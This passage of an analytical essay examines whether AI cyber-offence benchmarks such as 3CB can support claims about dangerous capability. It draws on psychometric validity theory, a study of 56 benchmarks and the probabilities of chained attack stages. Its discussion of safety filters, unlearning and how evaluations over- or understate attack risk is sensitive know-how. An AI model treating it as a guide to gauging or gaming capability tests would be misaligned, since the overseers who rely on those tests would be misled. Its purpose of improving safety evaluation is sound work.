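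The best objection to the scoring inference is that the model may have found the flag in some other way. Caban describes an audit of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software tools). Seven had flawed tasks, and in one case an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Checking automatically for a flag avoids disagreements between graders but does not detect shortcuts. 3CB also counts one success in at least ten attempts as a pass, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying but not for one with a single chance.

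Having only one item per tactic weakens the generalization inference more than any other. *It does not have to be either or!* explains, in a discussion of medical exams, that this inference needs several measurements from a sample of items that represents the domain well. Fourteen challenges might be an adequate sample for estimating a model's average performance, but the claim of broad capability is about every tactic, and the evaluator has only one result for each. Suppose that a pass gives a 90% chance that the model is competent across that tactic, and that the errors are independent. The chance that it is competent in all 14 tactics is then 0.9 to the power of 14, or about 23%. The figure would be higher if models that are good at one tactic tend to be good at the others, but coverage can't show whether they do.

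Extrapolation is vulnerable because a sandbox leaves out much of what makes real attacks hard. The model is given a task known to be solvable, and the target may have no working organisation around it and nobody trying to stop the intruder. Sandbox results can also understate what the model could do in a real attack, since a real attacker could give it better tools or help it when it gets stuck. The objection is therefore that the evaluator does not know how sandbox results relate to real ones. Kane thought that extrapolation should rest on an understanding of how the test resembles the real activity, such as whether both require the same processes.

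Even if all of this held, the decision would still depend on where the threshold is. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, warn that a badly chosen threshold can make a conclusion invalid even when the measurement is perfect. ATT&CK gives no reason to treat a model that solves 13 challenges as high risk and one that solves 12 as limited risk. Kane's point about the remedial course also applies. Adding safeguards only to models above the threshold makes sense if the safeguards work and if the models below it need them much less.

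Agreement among experts supports only a small part of this argument. A panel of penetration testers can confirm that a challenge is a sensible example of its tactic, which supports part of the generalization inference. If they also look for shortcuts, they can strengthen the scoring inference. But their ratings of a challenge's content cannot show that a particular model avoided the shortcuts or could solve another challenge in the same tactic, and they do not support the extrapolation or decision inferences.

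A checklist for assessing how well people set up and dock a surgical robot has much stronger expert support than 3CB, since more than 50 experts from 13 countries agreed on its content. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* then examined the checklist using Kane's four inferences. It found good support for scoring, while support for generalization came mainly from agreement between independent raters. Extrapolation had only partial support, even though the assessment took place on a working robot, and the decision inference was the least developed. The study concluded that the evidence supported using the checklist for formative purposes but not yet for accreditation, which is the closer parallel to deciding whether to release a model.

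Weaknesses at different stages can also add up. Caban proposes a rough upper limit on the validity of an agent benchmark:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

The three terms stand for the validity of the tasks, the simulation and the grading. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and could not quantify the grading term for any of the five benchmark configurations he examined. Calculating such a number for a real cyber test would be unwise. But the formula shows why several fairly good stages can produce a poor overall result, and why improving coverage alone has limited benefits.

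### AI benchmarks by these standards

Few AI benchmarks come with anything like a full validity argument. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 papers, published up to 2024, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. From the remaining papers, 29 expert reviewers selected and assessed 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models.

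Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure. But 47.8% of the definitions were contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness" is one of their examples, and "overall offensive capability" would probably be another. This matters because Kane holds that an interpretation of scores is valid only if it is well defined.

Taxonomy-based tests do better on sampling. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from easily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some. Just over half (55.2%) used at least some targeted sampling, in which designers define a space of tasks and deliberately choose items from it. 3CB uses targeted sampling. Only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling.

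However, a test can be well targeted across categories and still use items chosen for convenience within them. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it do not predict how the model would handle larger numbers. 3CB's expert graded techniques partly by how easy they were to simulate, which could have a similar effect. Every tactic might have a challenge, but the challenges would disproportionately test techniques that are easy to simulate in a sandbox.

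The later steps of the argument had less support. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. 3CB is better than most here because it uses a mixed-effects analysis. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the kind of evidence needed for extrapolation. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to appeared in 53.4% of papers, but the reviewers counted quite modest evidence, such as an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better.

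These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review covers published conference papers, so it cannot show how well AI companies validate their internal tests of dangerous capabilities.

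Salaudeen and colleagues begin with the claim instead of the benchmark. They think a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what someone has measured. If a model can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the two call for similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning, which also involves things like common sense and adaptability.

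In the cyber case, the narrowest claim is that the model could solve more challenges like the 14 in the test. For this claim, Salaudeen and colleagues would ask whether the challenges cover the relevant content and whether the results hold up in other settings. A second claim, that the model could break into a simulated company network, is about a different outcome that an evaluator can observe, so the main question is whether the test scores predict it. The broadest claim is about overall offensive capability, a construct that nobody can observe directly. It needs evidence that the scores have the internal structure expected of that construct, agree with other measures of offensive skill, and do not simply reflect an unrelated ability. Coverage is relevant to all three claims, but it makes up a smaller share of the necessary evidence as the claims get broader.

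Claims about constructs also need what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a map of how a construct relates to other constructs and to what people can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation still lacks one, but they think existing benchmarks, though imperfect, can support narrower claims. The most reasonable response for someone with only a coverage-based score is to make a narrower claim.

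### Disputes over what validity includes

Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen argued in 2007 that Messick's treatment of every kind of validity as part of construct validity hides important differences between the ways people use tests. Salaudeen and colleagues largely follow them. If scores reliably predict an outcome that matters, a test may be valid for that purpose even when nobody agrees on what it measures. An evaluator could then use the 14 challenges to predict which models will succeed in simulated attacks, without first defining offensive capability. This approach has practical appeal, but it needs evidence that scores on the challenges predict that success, which coverage does not supply.

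*Terminology, Emphasis, and Utility in Validation* (2008), a reply to Lissitz and Samuelsen, accepts that test developers may define what they measure simply as performance on certain tasks. But the scores then support no richer interpretation, and the developers should label the test accordingly. By that standard, a fair name for a cyber score would be something like "number of ATT&CK challenges solved".

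Researchers also disagree about whether validity includes how people use a test. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores for their proposed uses. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this definition combines two incompatible concerns. He would use "validity" only for what scores mean and justify their use separately.

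Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the broader definition but thinks Messick is partly to blame for such separations. Messick summarised his theory in a table with columns for interpreting and using a test, and rows for the evidence behind the test and its consequences. He warned that the cells overlapped, but Shepard thinks the labels encouraged readers to treat them as separate. Cizek separates the columns, while the theorists Paul Newton and Stuart Shaw separate the rows. Shepard calls the table a mistake because it obscured Messick's main idea that validity is a single judgement.

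She mainly argues that a test's intended use affects what counts as good evidence from the start. A test used to place students in courses, for example, has to be especially precise around the pass mark. Similarly, two cyber tests could both cover all 14 tactics but need different items. One used to inform release decisions needs many items near the level at which a model becomes dangerous, while one used to compare models needs items across a wide range of difficulty.

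Shepard also worries that specialists would mislead the public by using "valid" more narrowly, because people who hear that a test is valid usually assume that it is adequate for its purpose. That kind of adequacy was at issue in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for better jobs, because the tests had a discriminatory effect and the company had no evidence that they related to job performance. A narrower meaning could also mislead people in AI regulation. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

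This dispute makes less difference to an AI developer than it might seem to, because Cizek and Shepard both think that someone has to justify using a score in a decision, whether or not they call that validation. Cizek's separation is convenient where one group builds a benchmark and another decides on releases, as long as the builders don't give the deciders the impression that the use of the scores has already been justified. Theorists have not settled the dispute, and *Clarifying the Terminology of Validity and the Investigative Stages of Validation* (2022) describes consensus on a definition as still elusive.

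Cizek also complained that the full programme is so demanding that nobody has completed it. This is a serious objection for AI companies, which may have only weeks to test a model. Shepard answers that researchers who can manage only one or two studies should use them to test the most important claims, rather than collect whatever data are easiest to get. For the 14-challenge test, that probably means adding a few more challenges for some tactics, or checking whether scores predict success in a simulated attack, before extending the test to more of ATT&CK.

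Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject Messick's approach more thoroughly. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On this view, validity is a property of the test itself and doesn't depend on how well anyone has argued for it. A thermometer can be valid even if nobody has argued that it measures temperature. In an earlier chapter, *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003) separate the question of what makes a test valid from the questions of how researchers can find out whether it is and when they should use the scores.

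Shepard objects that test scores usually have several causes. If both intelligence and practice on similar questions raise people's scores on an intelligence test, she thinks a judgement of validity should take the practice into account. She reads the definition as working only when the attribute explains all the variation in scores. On a looser reading, the attribute needs to explain only some of the variation, but then the definition is very easy to meet. A cyber test whose solutions had leaked into training data would still be valid as long as skill made some difference to the scores. Borsboom and colleagues accept that their concept is narrower, and that calling a test valid in their sense does not mean it is reliable, unbiased or good at predicting anything.

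The definition is simple, but coverage counts for less under it than under Messick's. A decathlon total summarises ten performances, but it does not cause an athlete to run faster or jump higher. Offensive capability might be a total of this kind, made up of separate skills in cracking passwords, moving between machines and hiding from defenders. If so, no test could be valid for measuring it in Borsboom's sense, even with a hundred items for every tactic. The claim that scores reflect a single capability would be more plausible if models that did well in one tactic also tended to do well in the others. But as Shepard notes with approval, Borsboom and colleagues are impatient with researchers who infer from correlations alone that an attribute exists.

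## The case that coverage matters little if abilities rise together

Employers who test job applicants face much the same choice as evaluators. They can build a test around the tasks of the job, or use general tests of reasoning, memory and knowledge. Kevin Murphy, an industrial psychologist at Pennsylvania State University, argued in 2009 that the two kinds predict performance almost equally well, even though it seems obvious that the first should do better. If the same holds for AI, an evaluator who wants to know which models are the best attackers needn't worry much about whether the test has an item for every tactic.

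### Murphy's argument from hiring

Murphy (2009), in *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things, but Validity Isn't One of Them*, criticised validating a selection test by comparing its content with the content of the job. He was concerned with predictive validity, which is how well applicants' scores predict their later performance. Murphy found little empirical evidence that a closer match improves prediction. He also thought the match could not matter much in many cases, because selection tests tend to correlate positively with one another.

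Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called positive manifold. Later analyses of cognitive tests concluded that matching a test's content to the job was largely irrelevant to predicting performance. *Positive Manifold Limits the Relevance of Content-Matching Strategies* (Murphy, Dzieweczynski and Zhang, 2009) extended this conclusion to most sets of selection tests that correlate positively with one another and with job performance. Its examples include tests of physical coordination, interview ratings, questionnaires about applicants' backgrounds, and work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job. Almost any combination of tests from such a set will predict performance about equally well, whether or not its content resembles the job.

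Some algebra shows why. Suppose an employer adds up the scores on k tests, each of which correlates at v with job performance and at r with every other test. The total then correlates with performance at

v × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With seven tests, and v and r both equal to 0.3, the result is 0.47. The formula does not depend on the tests' content, so any two sets of seven tests with the same v and r predict performance equally well.

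Content could still matter if it affected v. If tests that matched the job had a v of 0.35 and other tests had a v of 0.25, their total scores would correlate with performance at 0.55 and 0.40 respectively, and most employers would care about that difference. Positive correlations between tests therefore aren't enough to make content irrelevant. Murphy's argument also depends on the empirical claim that matching tests don't have a noticeably higher v. To make the same claim about cyber challenges, an evaluator would have to compare models' scores on them with some criterion, such as success in whole attacks.

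The argument casts doubt on the value of attack-specific tests as well as on the need for complete coverage. If all of a model's abilities rise together, a general test of programming or mathematics might rank models by offensive capability nearly as well as a test based on ATT&CK. The evaluator would save a lot of work by using the general test, but would have no reason to think that the ATT&CK challenges measured anything specific to attacks.

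### What a test can leave out

The same kind of algebra shows how much an evaluator loses by leaving out half the categories. Take 14 tactics with one test each, and divide them into two halves of k = 7. Give every test a variance of 1 and every pair of tests a correlation of r. The variance of each half's total is k + k(k − 1)r, because it combines k variances with k(k − 1) covariances. The covariance between the two totals is k²r, since each of the k tests in one half pairs with each of the k tests in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the halves:

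R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table gives results for three values of r. Its third column assumes that the two totals follow a joint normal distribution, so the chance that two randomly chosen models rank in opposite orders on the two halves is arccos(R)/π.

| Correlation between single tests (r) | Correlation between the halves (R) | Pairs of models in opposite orders | Correlation of one half with the full total |
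|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 16% | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 23% | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 36% | 0.85 |

At r = 0.5, a half-test that omits seven tactics ranks models almost the same way as the full test, so the coverage argument loses most of its force. At r = 0.3, the half-test can tell strong models from weak ones, but the two halves rank nearly a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders, which would matter to someone choosing between two similar models. At r = 0.1, the half-test accounts for only 19% of the variance in the total for the omitted seven tactics. It still correlates at 0.85 with the full total, but mainly because it makes up half of that total.

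R depends on the number of tests as well as on r. When r is 0.3, two halves correlate at 0.56 if each has three tests and at 0.93 if each has thirty. Murphy's argument therefore applies better to long test batteries than to an evaluation with 14 or 15 items. Such a short evaluation also has a smaller r, because luck affects any single pass or failure and weakens its correlation with everything else.

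Totals are also much easier to predict than single categories. Suppose an evaluator tests 13 tactics and wants to infer the result for a fourteenth. Even with r at 0.5, the total for the 13 accounts for only 46% of the variance in the remaining one. At 0.3 it accounts for 25%, and at 0.1 for 6%. Leaving out a tactic or two probably does little harm if the goal is only to rank models overall. But an evaluator cannot infer that a model lacks a particular dangerous skill from its results on the other tactics, even when abilities rise together fairly strongly.

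### The replies to Murphy

*"Content" Still Belongs With "Validity"* (Tonowski, 2009), one of twelve commentaries on Murphy's article, accepted the main thesis as important but raised several "Yes, but" objections. One is that Murphy separates a test's validity from its relation to the job, which is not how psychologists or lawyers usually use the words. Another is that employers sometimes use tests because their content differs, and the content must then be relevant. An employer who needs to know whether an applicant can speak Portuguese would learn little from a good arithmetic score, even if scores in the two correlate across applicants.

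Tonowski also argued that content matters for construct validity, and that many people outside psychology regard correlations as neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. AI regulators probably take the same view. A developer who argued that a model could not help with biological weapons because it had done badly on a mathematics test would convince very few of them, however strongly the two abilities were correlated.

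Murphy had partly allowed for this, writing that comparing the content of tests and jobs matters for whether people accept a test, whether an employer can defend it in court, and how open the employer is about how the test was developed. Those are good reasons for basing a cyber test on ATT&CK, but they do not make the scores more accurate.

Tonowski thought that Murphy's thesis might matter most for synthetic validity and for applying validity evidence from one job to another. In synthetic validation, researchers break jobs into components and use evidence about the components to predict how well a set of tests will work for a particular job. Several such studies have found that an equation built for one job predicts performance in other jobs just as well. We would expect this if Murphy is right, and it gives reason to doubt that separate scores for each tactic will show which models suit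 which kinds of attack.

Murphy (2009), in *Is Content-Related Evidence Useful in Validating Selection Tests?*, answered that the 12 papers presented very little evidence that content validation, as industrial psychologists usually carry it out, shows whether people who do well on a test will do well on the job. He granted that "content validity" means many different things and that psychologists should keep examining it, partly because employers use it so often. He thought evidence about content is best used to develop hypotheses about how scores relate to performance, which researchers then test in other ways. An evaluator could use ATT&CK this way by predicting that the lateral movement challenge will show which models can spread through a simulated network, then checking whether it does.

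The reply seems right about prediction, but it does little to weaken Tonowski's point about tests with different content. Schmidt (2012) continued the debate in *Cognitive tests used in selection can have content validity*, arguing that such tests can have content validity as well as criterion validity, so employers need not choose between the two. Three commentaries followed, and Schmidt answered them.

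A further difficulty is that there can be more than one kind of success. *Interpreting validity evidence* describes 1997 work by Murphy and Shiarella on employers who care about both task proficiency and organisational citizenship, such as helping colleagues. How well a set of tests predicts performance can then depend substantially on how much weight an employer gives to each. Cyberattacks also have different aims. An intruder who wants to copy documents unnoticed for a year needs to hide well, while one who wants to shut down a factory may not care about being noticed. Two tests that predict the average of these outcomes equally well could differ in how well they predict each one, so the content of the tests would matter again.

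### Evidence from 56 AI benchmarks

This applies to AI only if models' abilities rise together as people's do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. They used 17 for four capability concepts (knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarization) and 39 for seven safety concepts, including bias, refusal and privacy. The 11 concepts don't include cyber offence or biological threats, and every task takes a single exchange. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about challenges in which a model types commands over many steps.

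Desai and colleagues adapted a method that Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. If benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in similar orders, and a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should agree less. The team measured agreement with Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and ignore the sizes of the gaps between scores. They dropped four benchmarks that no longer separated the models and four whose results depended too much on output format, which left 48.

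Capability benchmarks agreed consistently with others for the same concept, but they often agreed just as well with benchmarks for a different concept. Only summarization was distinct from the other concepts. Otherwise, the results are roughly what Murphy's argument requires. An evaluator who replaced some reasoning benchmarks with knowledge benchmarks would get much the same ranking of models.

Rankings can hide patterns in the individual answers, so the team also analysed those. They used a standard formula from item response theory, a branch of test statistics:

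P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the AI model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single ability for each AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used both versions to predict the one-fifth of answers they had held back. If the benchmarks depend on different abilities, the version with separate abilities should predict better.

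AUC, the measure of success, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks were therefore at least as distinct from one another as from knowledge benchmarks.

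By contrast, correlations between safety benchmarks for the same concept were often weak, and for refusal, safety detection and bias they were frequently close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of bad design, since a concept like bias may have several parts that need not be correlated. Refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) were the clearest case of two separate traits. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and fitting separate abilities raised AUC by 0.062.

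Those results matter for cyber tests because a model passes an offensive challenge only if it has the skill and complies with the request. Skills may rise together across models while compliance varies independently. For instance, safety filters lowered the scores of OpenAI's o1 models on 3CB, and a general reasoning test would not have predicted those failures.

### One ability or several

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of different concepts does not account for general model ability, a single dominant dimension that may drive performance on many benchmarks. They suggest that future work could remove the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation, and see what structure remains. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks then formed separate groups, models would have distinct abilities that the general one had hidden.

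Even a strong general dimension would not show that models have a single underlying ability. Researchers have run simulations in which eight independent factors produce positive correlations between tests, just as one general factor does. Suppose there are eight unrelated skills, and each challenge draws equally on four of them. Two challenges chosen at random share two skills on average, which gives an average correlation of 0.5. Every challenge could correlate positively with most of the others even though no general offensive capability exists.

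Whether the scores reflect one ability or eight separate skills makes little difference for ranking models. It matters more to Borsboom and colleagues, who hold that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. It also matters for predicting what happens when a model changes. Improving a single ability should raise every score, but if there are eight skills, a developer could improve one and raise only the scores of challenges that use it.

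A shared test format can also produce correlations. Desai and colleagues tested whether pairs of benchmarks agreed more when they shared a concept or when they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free-form answers graded by a language model. Both had an effect, but the coefficient for format was about twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). When they classified formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

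All of 3CB's challenges have the same basic format, so models that handle terminals well will tend to do better on all of them. Suppose the challenges correlate with each other at 0.3, and half of this comes from the shared format. Scores on two sets of seven challenges each would then correlate at 0.75, but at only 0.60 with the effect of format removed. Positive correlations among the challenges in a cyber test could therefore make performance on the omitted tactics look more predictable than it is.

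Evaluators could check for some of these problems fairly easily. Desai and colleagues tested whether a benchmark correlates more strongly with others under the same label than with those under a different one. One version of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, gives a model a short passage and asks a question the passage does not answer, such as which of two people is strong. A biased model might name the man, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average.

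The same comparison would give a cyber test, like any other, the external evidence that Messick wanted. The team has released its data and suggests that developers of new benchmarks could run some of the same models on them and compare the results at relatively low cost. A cyber evaluator would have to add other offensive tests, since the dataset has no group of them. A test whose scores turned out to correlate with scores on ordinary programming tests might still predict which models make good attackers.

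### Correlations among models of different sizes

The correlation between abilities depends on which models a researcher includes. The open models in the 2026 study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and bigger models usually do better at almost everything. Positive correlations across that range might reflect little more than differences in size and amount of training.

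Suppose that half the models in a sample are small and average 20% on every tactic, and the other half are large and average 80%. Within each group, scores on different tactics are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The gap between the groups contributes 30², or 900, to the variance of each score, and differences within the groups contribute 15², or 225. The correlation between any two tactics across the whole sample is therefore 900/1,125, or 0.8. If fourteen tactics were split into two sets of seven, average scores on the two sets would correlate at 0.97, and coverage would seem almost irrelevant.

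Among the large models, however, a high score on one tactic would not help predict the score on any other. Release decisions usually concern large models, so the correlation of 0.8 would be the wrong one to use. An evaluator needs correlations among models of roughly similar general ability, and these are harder to estimate because a single company has few such models and their scores are close together.

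Desai and colleagues resampled whole families of models when calculating how uncertain their results were, because models in the same family tend to have similar scores. They also found similar patterns when they separately analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it. This makes it less likely that progress over time explains the results, but each group can still contain both small and large models.

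Strong models can differ considerably in what they do well, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did on 3CB. Such differences can occur even when scores on different challenges are positively correlated overall. At a correlation of 0.3, about 40% of model pairs would rank in opposite orders on two individual challenges if scores were normally distributed.

An employer with one vacancy can often choose the best applicant from a ranking alone, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to know whether it can do serious harm. Correlations can't show this because they don't measure absolute levels of ability. If every model's score on every tactic rose by 20 percentage points, all the correlations would stay the same.

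### Changes to one ability at a time

Murphy's argument concerns people whose abilities nobody has deliberately separated. Developers can try to separate a model's abilities by filtering texts on dangerous subjects out of its training data, or by unlearning, which means further training to remove particular knowledge or skills. Both methods are meant to make the model worse in one area without changing its other abilities.

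Suppose scores on general biology and on a dangerous specialist subject correlate at 0.8 across ordinary models, and a developer then filters the specialist subject out of a new model's training data. If the filter works, the model does well on general biology and badly on the specialist subject, so an evaluator who relies on the old correlation will overestimate the danger. If the developer only believes the filter worked, the high general score cannot confirm it, so someone has to test the specialist subject directly.

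Training can also make a model better at one task than its scores in other areas suggest. This might happen if a company trained a model heavily on finding software vulnerabilities. Underestimating a skill is the more dangerous error, because the evaluator would have no warning from the rest of the test.

Safeguards in released products can also break the pattern. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Claude Fable 5 but without Fable's safeguards. A test of general reasoning alone would barely distinguish the two, although a member of the public could get far less help with an attack from Fable. As developers target particular dangers more precisely, evaluators can rely less on correlations from models without such targeted changes, and they have more reason to test each of those dangers separately.

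## The case that whole attacks, not categories, should be tested

A developer can test every dangerous skill separately and still not know whether a model can combine them. Guessing a password or mapping a network does little harm unless the intruder goes on to steal valuable files or shut down important machines. Some evaluators therefore want to test complete attacks, or the stages that require the most resources from attackers, and think a list of tactics is a poor guide to either.

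The security company Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, built the benchmark *CyScenarioBench* on this view. *CyScenarioBench* describes three levels of testing. A task-level test covers one skill, a path-level test covers a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack, and a campaign-level test simulates a full attack with several possible routes. The higher levels add what Irregular calls orchestration, which means choosing, ordering and adapting techniques as the situation changes. For instance, an intruder moving through a network has to keep track of which passwords open which machines and decide when to move on.

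According to Irregular, models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Its description of the benchmark gives no figures for this. Irregular also argues that task-only tests underestimate risk because they hide such failures, but this seems backwards. If a model passes every task but cannot combine them, a task-only test makes it look more dangerous than it is.

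Some release thresholds also refer to whole attacks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the critical level for cyber offence if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. It also reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. The second route involves only part of an attack, so OpenAI evidently thinks one skill can be dangerous enough on its own.

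### The arithmetic of chained stages

Suppose an attack has n necessary stages, and a model succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. The whole attack then succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success at each stage | 14-stage attack | 32-stage attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 23% | 3% |
| 95% | 49% | 19% |
| 99% | 87% | 72% |

(The figure of 23% also came up in connection with Kane's generalization inference, where it concerned how far an evaluator can trust fourteen passes. Here it concerns the attack itself.)

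If a model improves from 90% to 99% at every stage, its average score rises by nine points, but its chance of completing a 14-stage attack almost quadruples. A test that counts any success as a pass would probably miss the change. 3CB gives a model at least ten attempts at each challenge. Even a model that succeeds on half its attempts would have about a 99% chance of passing all 14 challenges, but its chance of getting through 14 stages in a row with one attempt at each would be 1 in 16,384.

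Real attacks seldom meet these assumptions, and most of the differences help the attacker. Most obviously, an intruder can try again. With five independent tries at each stage, the 50% model succeeds at a stage 97% of the time and completes the attack 64% of the time. An attacker can also retry the whole attack on another target. If each attack has a 23% chance of success, a criminal who doesn't care which company pays has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once against ten targets.

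Retries help less when defenders might detect the failed attempts. Suppose the 50% model can try as often as it likes, but each failure has a 10% chance of getting it caught, which ends the attack. Its chance of passing a stage is then 0.5/0.55, or 91%, and its chance of completing all 14 is 26%. Without the risk of detection, it would always succeed eventually. A test on a network with no defenders can therefore greatly overstate how much retrying helps.

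Alternative routes raise an attacker's chance of success much as retries do. An attacker with three independent routes, each with a 23% chance of success, succeeds 54% of the time. Some routes are also shorter, since an intrusion can skip several of ATT&CK's tactics. A route with seven stages, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds 48% of the time.

Failures may also be correlated. If half of all networks are poorly defended, and a model succeeds at 99% of stages on those and 81% on the rest, its average is still 90%. But it completes 46% of 14-stage attacks, twice as many as the simple calculation predicts. Correlation between repeated tries at the same stage has the opposite effect, since a model that fails because it lacks some knowledge probably won't succeed in another ten tries.

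If an evaluator knows only that a model succeeds at each of an attack's 14 stages 90% of the time, and not how the failures are related, the model's chance of completing the attack could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. At 99% per stage, it must be between 86% and 99%. Testing stages separately therefore narrows the estimate much only when the model is almost perfect at each one. These ranges also assume that the success rates are those the model would achieve during an attack. Separate challenges cannot measure those rates if the model does worse when it has to remember earlier discoveries and fix its own errors.

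A human helper changes the calculation most. A model that succeeds 99% of the time at each of 13 stages but only 5% of the time at the fourteenth would complete about 4% of attacks alone. If a person took over the fourteenth stage and succeeded 95% of the time, they would complete 83% of attacks together. A test of autonomous attacks would rate this model as nearly harmless, although it would be very useful to a criminal with the skill needed for that stage.

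There is some evidence that people can help in this way. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had models move through a simulated company network in two scenarios, of nine and ten steps. The models completed more steps with plans written by experts than with their own. Even with expert plans, they often failed, partly because they issued faulty commands and lost track of credentials.

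### The attacker's costliest obstacles

Probabilities leave out how much time and money each stage takes. Suppose a criminal group needs 60 days to find a usable software flaw and two days for each of 13 other stages. On a test with one item per stage, a model that did the 13 other stages instantly would score 13 out of 14 but save the group only 26 days. A model that could only find the flaw, also instantly, would score 1 out of 14 and save 60 days.

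Google DeepMind built an evaluation framework around such differences. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, March 2025) argues that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could drastically reduce the time or expertise needed for the stages of an attack that used to require a lot of either. The team compares its method to measuring inflation. It wants to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, as statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods.

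To fill the basket, the team analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents. They selected seven types of attack that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, two kinds of attack on web applications, and attacks that use previously unknown flaws.

The next step is to look for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for attackers. The team used detailed reconstructions of past attacks from Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. The team acknowledges that these estimates are subjective and depend on context.

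Evaluators then design tests to measure how much a model reduces the resources needed to get past each bottleneck. For example, they can compare its speed with a person's or check how easily it repeats a task against many targets. Finally, they run the tests and combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher for models that could greatly reduce the resources an attack needs.

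In a first trial, Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from the security firm Pattern Labs. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved both of the simplest challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones, for a total of 11. The team concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

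The model succeeded at 40% of challenges in operational security (which includes avoiding detection), 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages fit scores of 6 out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16, which add up to the reported 11 out of 50. If so, one more success in reconnaissance would have doubled that score. The gap between operational security and exploitation is harder to explain by chance, but it could partly reflect a different mix of easy and hard challenges.

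This is a better basis for choosing test items than a rule of one per tactic, because it gives a reason for testing some stages more heavily than others. But the trial did not test whole attacks. Some challenges involved pursuing a broader objective in a simulated network, while others concerned a single service or machine. The main results are success rates, with a chart of potential cost reductions but no measured saving in time or money. The framework also uses taxonomies. The team organised the challenges using ATT&CK and Lockheed Martin's seven-stage attack chain, and reported that existing evaluations often neglect evasion and persistence, which is a gap in coverage.

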